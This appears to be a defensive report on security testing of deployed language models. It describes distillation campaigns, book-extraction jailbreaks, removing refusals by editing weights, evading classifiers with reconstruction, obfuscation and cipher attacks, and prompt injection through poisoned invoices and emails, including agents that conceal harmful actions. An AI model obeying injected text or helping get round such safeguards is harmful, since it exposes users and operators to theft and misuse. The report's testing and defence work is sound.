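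A provider's red team can rehearse such a campaign. The testers get accounts with different payment methods and pick a narrow, harmless skill to copy, such as explaining bank fees. They record how many exchanges they collect before someone notices, then train a small model on them. Comparing the model's scores on new questions before and after training shows how much the exchanges improved it. Training other copies of the small model on a tenth and a hundredth of the data shows how early the provider has to detect the campaign. The testers should also send heavy but legitimate traffic and count how often the provider wrongly blocks it.

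Anthropic has made trial copies of this kind. It reports that they improved significantly in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the real campaigns collected, but it has not published the figures.

Providers can also make the replies less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The three US agencies suggest subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers, though a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. They also warn that the companies behind these campaigns check the quality of the replies they collect, partly to detect such measures.

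Tests of these defences should account for attackers who adapt. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A provider should therefore test every model it still sells.

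### The 2026 accusations and replies

Three American developers alleged in February 2026 that others had tried to extract their models' capabilities. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had not replied publicly when the trade site TechInformed reported the story.

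In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the accusation (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

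In September, the three agencies accused six Chinese companies, and Anthropic accused seven. Five names appear on both lists. Anthropic gave these totals for its own models:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
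| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

It gave no totals for the other two. It said that SenseTime had bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models.

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request that Bloomberg sent outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Alibaba had not responded to an earlier accusation in June when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and said distillation was a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation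 is common, but that does not rebut the charge of using fake accounts.

The evidence comes from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind Anthropic's attributions. Anthropic also competes with these companies and favours export controls against China. The September documents are hard to reconcile. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models. The agencies also say DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September of that year. The number of exchanges does not show how much a student model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how far China's wider AI sector relies on distillation.

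Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Those requests contained internal company code and working passwords. No test of a model's weights would reveal such a leak. 林 advises buyers to ask a supplier which companies will process their requests and whether anyone will train on them. The bank should ask its own supplier the same questions.

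### Recovering training text

If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model may assign every token in it a probability close to 100%. Small differences in that probability compound over a long passage. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99% will reproduce them all 61% of the time, but at 90% per token it will do so about once in 200 attempts.

In the standard test, a tester takes 100 tokens known to be in the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If the reply contained a long enough match, they kept asking for more until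 the system returned a refusal or an end-of-book message, or the budget ran out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used the random-variation jailbreak of Hughes and colleagues. They measured success as the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches, since a short match could be a coincidence. These are the results of single runs on the first Harry Potter novel:

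| System | Variations needed to start | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The table does not rank the four systems by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and did not try to extract as much as possible from any of them.

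Harry Potter is not typical either. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study, by Cooper and colleagues in 2025, had found to be heavily memorised by the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. However, they recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, two of them copyrighted and two older. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

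The results matter in copyright disputes. In two American rulings that found training on books could be fair use, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court has ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

The bank is worried about customer data in the old chats it used for fine-tuning. Its test plan adds invented account numbers to the training data of a test version of the model. A model that wasn't trained on a given number of eight random digits has a one in 100 million chance of producing it, so a single exact match is strong evidence of memorisation. The testers should turn off document search first. Otherwise, the number may have come from the bank's files instead of the model's weights.

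### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, without trying to reproduce it. The answer alone can do harm. If the bank had fine-tuned a model only on chats with customers in debt, anyone who could show that a chat was in the training data would know that the customer had been in debt.

The simplest method uses the quantity that training reduces, −log p(*x*), where *x* is the text of the record. This value is usually lower for text the model trained on than for similar new text, so a low value suggests membership. But some sentences have low values under any model, so a better test compares the value with one from a second model that did not train on the disputed data.

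To measure the risk, the bank could hold back some chats at random, fine-tune on the rest and see how well the method separates the two groups. Random selection is important because if the held-back chats were all newer, the method might only be detecting changes in the bank's products.

Suppose the method flags 30% of the chats used in training and 1% of the others. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 chats, of which only 100 were used in training, it will flag 30 correctly and 99 wrongly. The bank should therefore report both error rates and look separately at unusual chats, which a model may memorize more than routine ones.

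Testers can also use the invented account numbers to check for leakage at this layer. If a model assigns a higher probability to a planted number than to 999 out of 1,000 similar, unplanted numbers, it has probably retained some information about the planted one, even if it never outputs it. Extracting a record is stronger evidence that it was in the training data, but failing to extract it does not show that it was absent.

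### Stolen and open weights

Someone who steals the weight files doesn't need to recover parameters or build a copy. The thief might be an employee, or a hacker who reaches the storage server, and may never send the model a prompt. Penetration testers test for this risk by checking who can read the files, how the developer encrypts them and whether anyone would notice a very large transfer. In its review of testing tools, OWASP separates theft during development from theft from a running system, because the files may be on different machines that different people control.

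Someone who steals a model's weights has the same access as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. This white-box access removes rate limits, account bans and any filters that ran outside the model. It lets testers compute the exact probability that the model will output a passage, rather than estimate it from hundreds of samples, and search for jailbreaks numerically, as Zou and colleagues did. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor.

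People with the weights can also edit them. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a recognisable pattern of internal activity. Changing the weights to suppress this pattern can stop most refusals while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact. This needs no further training, unlike the harmful fine-tuning an attacker can do through a service. The developer cannot undo the edit or recall the copies.

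A refusal rate measured on an open model as released describes what ordinary users will see, but it is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the model. Testers should also measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, which is a capability evaluation.

OWASP advises testers to run white-box attacks if a real attacker could obtain the model's weights, and says they may skip them otherwise. But an attacker without the weights may still be able to develop attacks on a substitute model. In OWASP's example, a tester trains a separate model to estimate horses' ages from photographs, searches for pictures that mislead it, and finds that some also fool the real target. A distilled copy of a language model could serve the same purpose, as Vicuna may have done for GPT-3.5 in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

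Anthropic warns that a distilled copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. In its own trials, copies could gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when trained on exchanges that contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, a filter that blocks dangerous questions will not stop a copy from gaining dangerous abilities. Whoever trains the copy can still teach it to refuse, so testers need to examine the copy itself.

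### What a tester can measure through an API

A tester who has access only to a model's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends it requests, can measure some of these risks well but cannot measure others at all.

| Risk | What an API test can measure | What needs other access |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery | Whether any combination of settings reveals logits, and the cost of each one | Confirming that the recovered numbers are right |
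| Distillation | Exchanges collected before the provider reacts, and the quality of a trial copy | Whether a competitor has already done it, which only the provider's logs can show |
| Training-data extraction | The share of known passages that the model reproduces within a budget | A search of the training data for passages worth trying |
| Membership inference | Error rates, if the API gives probabilities for text that the tester supplies | A list of what was and was not in the training data |
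| Weight theft | Nothing | A penetration test of servers and staff access |
| Edited weights | Nothing | A copy of the weights |

An API change that blocks an attack can also block the test for it. OpenAI used to return log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, which membership inference needs, but it withdrew that option in 2023. Outside testers must now rely on weaker evidence from the model's replies, while the provider can still compute the exact values. The bank should therefore ask its supplier to run the membership test on the fine-tuned model and report the false-positive and false-negative rates.

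## Filters and output handling at the output layer

A finished reply can cause harm in two ways. It may contain text that should not leave the system, such as another customer's balance or instructions for making a weapon. Or it may look harmless to a reader while other software treats part of it as a command. If the bank's assistant includes web code in a reply, the customer's browser may run it, and a filter that looks for secrets and dangerous advice isn't designed to catch it. Testers should examine these problems separately because they need different fixes.

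### How an output classifier works

An output classifier is a model that scores how likely a reply is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any reply that scores above it. Unlike a list of forbidden words, a classifier can detect a harmful reply in wording that nobody anticipated.

The simplest output filter scores the reply once the model has finished it, but the user sees nothing until then. Most chat products show the words as the model writes them, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a classifier built at Anthropic that scores the reply after every token. The score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold.

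The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error. Testers should therefore check what reaches the user as well as the classifier's log.

Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this by giving some positions more weight than others. If *z*ₜ is the raw score at position *t*, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the weight of that position in training is

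*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the conversation. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the classifier can rate the opening as harmless at little cost. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm ends the reply. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

### Thresholds and rare harm

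A filter's recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The filter catches 99 harmful requests and misses one. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is harmful, although both rates sound excellent. If π is the share of all requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the harmful share of the flagged requests is

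π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Moving the threshold might change the results as follows. The rates in the first and last rows are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90% | 0.01% | 10 | About 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Original | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | About 10,000 | 1.0% |
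| Lower | 100% | 1% | 0 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Ten thousand false alarms are a nuisance if the service passes flagged requests to a weaker model, but they would be a disaster if the bank froze every flagged customer's account.

A test set that is half harmful and half harmless hides this problem, because 99.9% of the same filter's flags on it would be correct. Small test sets are misleading too. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, a tester who tries 1,000 harmless requests has a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms.

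A filter's recall depends on which attacks the testers use. An attacker who sends 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But the filter flags the attempts it blocks, so the operator may notice the attacker.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks and add newly invented attacks. Sharma and colleagues used the result and a set of harmless conversations to fine-tune one classifier for incoming messages and another for replies. They also trained the input classifier to block messages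 that set up a code, because the output classifier might miss harmful content in a coded reply.

Anthropic tested two versions of its filters in different ways. To test the first, a prototype, it recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests from Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to sell.

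The second version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automatically generated jailbreak attempts instead of human attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account, reports that the classifiers cut the ASR, here the share of attempts that succeeded, from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals, about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

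In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers used ciphers, role play and innocent substitutes for chemical names. Anthropic had made the task easier than a real attack by telling participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week.

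### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless document, such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier that receives only the answer may mistake it for a recipe.

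These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This increased computation by half, so they added a first stage that uses less computation to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it does not refuse anything.

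In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which is cheap because it reuses the guarded model's own internal activity. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the raw scores of the probe and a separate classifier:

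*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

Red-teamers attacked each system with eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer at least six of them with half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
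| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer system clearly uses much less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

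Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of red teaming. Bounty hunters had not found one for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the older system in the paper's table, which the researchers had tuned to refuse less.

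### The classifiers launched with Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flags a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

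Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
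| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow |

Subjects outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers include scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers cover some of these. A tester who got the bank's assistant to write a scam letter might therefore have found a real problem, but would not have bypassed the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt. If the bank built its assistant on Fable 5, it would still need its own filter for customers' balances.

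Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request allowed through by a slight misjudgment is still unlikely to be dangerous. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers had only reached the safety margin, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

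Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity follows the same reasoning. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The safeguards reduced the model's usefulness most in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every question. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to another model on biology questions. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology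 and molecular design, so professional researchers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Testers also need to know which model wrote each answer. When Fable launched, Anthropic silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models. After a backlash, it switched to openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A tester who received a worse answer without being told could have mistaken a filter's effect for a weakness of the model.

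Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps strong safeguards on its cybersecurity and biology abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with a beneficial use for those abilities can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

### When other software trusts the reply

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the second problem as passing a model's text to other components without enough validation or cleaning. Because users can influence what the model writes, they gain indirect access to those components. Even a perfect content filter would not solve this problem. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* advises programmers to treat the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input.

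| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | It runs code from the reply in the customer's logged-in session (cross-site scripting) | Encode the reply so that code appears as plain text |
| Database | It treats part of a name or number as a command (SQL injection) | Send the command and the values separately |
| Command shell | It runs a command from the reply, possibly giving an attacker control of the server | Call fixed functions and check every value passed to them |
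| File system | It opens a file outside the intended folder (path traversal) | Refuse any path that leads outside the folder |

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to find her payments to Mr O'Brien. The assistant passes the name to software that builds a database query, in which an apostrophe marks the end of a name. The database reads the name as "O" and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. The result is probably just an error message, but an attacker could choose a "name" whose second half is a working command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so nothing in the name can change the command.

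That repair is not enough if the model writes the whole query. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks a chat assistant for a query that deletes every table in a database. This query is well formed, so checking its punctuation will not help. The bank should give the assistant a database account that can only read the current customer's records.

Conventional security tests suit this problem because testers can run them without the model. The bank's test plan already includes feeding prepared replies into the chat window, and testers can do the same everywhere else the assistant's text goes. For the chat window, a reply could contain the code for bold type. If the window shows the symbols, it is treating the reply as text. If it shows a bold word, it is interpreting at least some code, and the testers should find out how much. For the database, they can use names with apostrophes and compare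 the query log with the query they expected.

The receiving software usually treats the same text the same way every time, so one failure is enough to prove a flaw. A test that goes through the model is less certain because the model may refuse to write the text or may phrase it differently. Testers should still run such a test afterwards to find out how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. They should also check that the repair leaves legitimate text intact, including names with apostrophes such as O'Brien.

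A second safeguard can limit the damage if the first fails. OWASP recommends a content security policy, instructions that tell the browser which sites a page may load material from. If the bank's policy had allowed images only from its own site, the browser would not have requested the picture that sent a customer's balance to the merchant.

### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a fraudster asks the bank's assistant which details a caller must give to reset a password. Another day, he asks how long the bank holds a payment to a new recipient, and later, what size of payment prompts a phone call. Honest customers ask these questions too, but together the answers help him pose as a customer and move her money without attracting attention.

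No threshold on single answers would solve this problem. Each answer deserves a low score, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block answers to honest customers. An exchange classifier might detect the pattern if the fraudster asked everything in one conversation, but not if he started a new one for each question. Some of Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers also broke harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. Reconstruction attacks are easier to catch because the pieces come together within a single exchange.

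Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a filter that leaks some answers can still be useful. If an attacker needs detailed answers on ten independent steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. The bank has no such protection, because the fraudster needs three answers and the assistant gives them to anyone who asks.

The operator therefore has to look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The bank could count each account's monthly questions about its security procedures. But the fraudster may use several accounts, and a customer who has just lost her phone may ask all three questions in ten minutes, so a high count should lead to an extra identity check before the next large payment, not to a refusal.

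To test this, the red team can list facts that would be dangerous in combination and have one tester try to collect them over several sessions and accounts. Another tester plays the customer with the lost phone. The team records how many facts the first tester obtained, whether the bank linked the sessions, and whether the second tester got help. It should also check whether the same facts are on the bank's public help pages. If they are, filtering the assistant's answers does not protect anyone, and the bank needs procedures that still work when a fraudster knows them.

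## Retrieved content, tools and agents at the deployment layer

A model that passes every safety test in a chat window can still lose a bank money once the bank builds an assistant around it. In the chat window, only the user can give the model text, and the worst outcome is a bad reply. The bank's assistant also reads documents written by merchants, and some of its replies trigger money transfers. If it keeps notes between conversations, an instruction it reads in one conversation may still affect a customer months later.

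Configuration can matter as much as the model. If the refund software accepts whatever account number the model supplies, anyone who can influence the model can choose where the money goes. The same model is much harder to exploit if the software takes the account number from the customer's login. A developer's safety results for a model therefore do not carry over to the bank's product, and the bank should repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool, a document source or a permission.

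### From an invoice to a refund

In the refund version of the attack, the merchant hides an instruction in an invoice to try to make the bank's assistant send him money. The bank's software splits each invoice into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.

Later a customer asks why the shop charged her twice. The software computes an embedding for her question and looks for passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, the usual score is

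cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|),

which is 1 when the directions match exactly. The merchant cannot see her question, but he can guess that customers will ask about double charges and mention them beside his hidden sentence, which raises the score.

The software then adds the passage to the model's input, along with the bank's instructions and the customer's question. If the model follows the merchant's sentence, it writes a refund request in the right format, and the payment software acts on it. The bank has a chance to stop the attack at each step:

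| Step | Control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence enters the document store | Keep only the date, items and amounts, and discard free text | Honest notes that a customer may need |
| The search finds it | Search only documents that belong to this customer | This invoice, which does belong to her |
| It joins the bank's instructions | Have a separate model with no tools read the invoice and return only fixed fields | False values in those fields |
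| The model follows it | Train the model to resist, and screen passages for instructions | Wording that neither the training nor the filter covered |
| The model requests a refund | Check the account, the limit and the original payment in ordinary code | A refund that meets every rule but that nobody wanted |
| The software pays | Show the customer the real details and ask her to confirm | A customer who confirms without reading |

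The confirmation screen should take its details from the payment software. If the model writes the text, the merchant's sentence can influence that too.

Testers should try the attack with all the controls on, then switch them off one at a time in a test copy. Otherwise a strict refund check could hide a passage filter that never worked, and the bank would find out only when it added a tool without such a check.

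### Why a model cannot just ignore instructions in data

A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, using the same weights regardless of who wrote those tokens. It therefore has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases by keeping data separate from commands. Developers can put special markers around retrieved text, but training only makes the model more likely to heed them.

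An attacker can also imitate the markers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2026 competition in which some successful attacks used fake delimiters or invented messages from the user and the assistant. Software can strip exact copies of the real markers from a document, but the model may still treat a rough imitation as genuine.

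Ignoring every instruction in a document would also make the assistant less useful. A customer may ask it to follow the payment steps on an invoice, and a programmer may ask an agent to install software according to its manual. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on what the user asked for, not on whether the sentence is phrased as a command. For this reason, AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a defence, includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent whose defence blocks all third-party instructions would resist the attacks but couldn't complete tasks that depend on the helpful ones.

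### Training the model and limiting its tools

Trained resistance lowers the chance that the model follows a planted instruction, while limits in code reduce the damage when it does. If the assistant reads *N* poisoned documents, follows a share *p* of them, and can lose at most *D* dollars each time, the expected loss is at most

*N* × *p* × *D*.

If an attacker sends 10,000 poisoned invoices and 0.5% succeed, the bank can expect to lose up to $2,500 with a refund limit of $50, or up to $250,000 with a limit of $5,000. The bank can set the refund limit exactly, but it can only estimate the success rate, which a new attack may raise overnight.

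Code can reject a refund of $60, but it cannot determine whether the customer wanted a refund of $40. A cap on each refund also does little to stop a merchant who collects many small ones, so the bank must also cap the total refunded to each recipient.

In a stricter design, the assistant chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted text. One model sees only the customer's request and plans the steps. Another reads the invoice but has no tools, and returns only an amount and a date. The invoice can supply a wrong amount, but it cannot add a refund to the plan. This design does not suit tasks that cannot be planned in advance, such as "do whatever this letter from the tax office requires".

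*StepGuard* places a guard model between the agent and its tools to judge each proposed action before the software carries it out. The guard can weigh context that fixed rules cannot, but it is also a model and can make mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that developers need limits in the system's design as well as better training. Their results show that training alone was not enough for the models they tested. They did not compare the two approaches directly, so the results don't show how much a particular limit would help.

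### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test of indirect prompt injection, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in simulated offices, bank accounts, travel-booking sites and Slack workspaces. Each security case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as inside an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 such pairs in AgentDojo.

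After each AgentDojo run, ordinary code checks whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model that the agent's reply might mislead. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's task as if the user had requested it. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

Testers should report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes as well as the ASR, because an agent that refuses to open emails would never fall for an attack hidden in one. They also need to say what counts as a successful attack. In a human contest on AgentDojo tasks, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks in the same paper only had to make the agent complete the attacker's task, which is easier.

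AgentDojo describes its original attacks and defences as relatively simple, so its scores are best used to compare versions of a system under the same conditions. The bank could score its own invoice test with a script that compares the dummy account's balance before and after.

### The public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two large competitions with the UK AI Security Institute in which people attacked agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations. Every model violated every kind of policy at least once.

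Attacks hidden in third-party content succeeded much more often than attacks typed by the user. For breaches of confidentiality, the success rates were 29.8% and 7.8% respectively. Overall, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, which is only about 3.4%, so these two rates probably use a different denominator. The comparison between them is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues report, covered only indirect injection. In each of 41 scenarios, participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or a section of a web page. They had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. For example, an agent sorting someone's inbox might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

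| Competition | Attempts | Successes | Participants | Models | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | The agent broke a stated policy |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 | 8,648 | 464 | 13 | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed it |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR per attempt in the later competition, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These final figures leave out four scenarios from an opening round, and developers have since released newer models.

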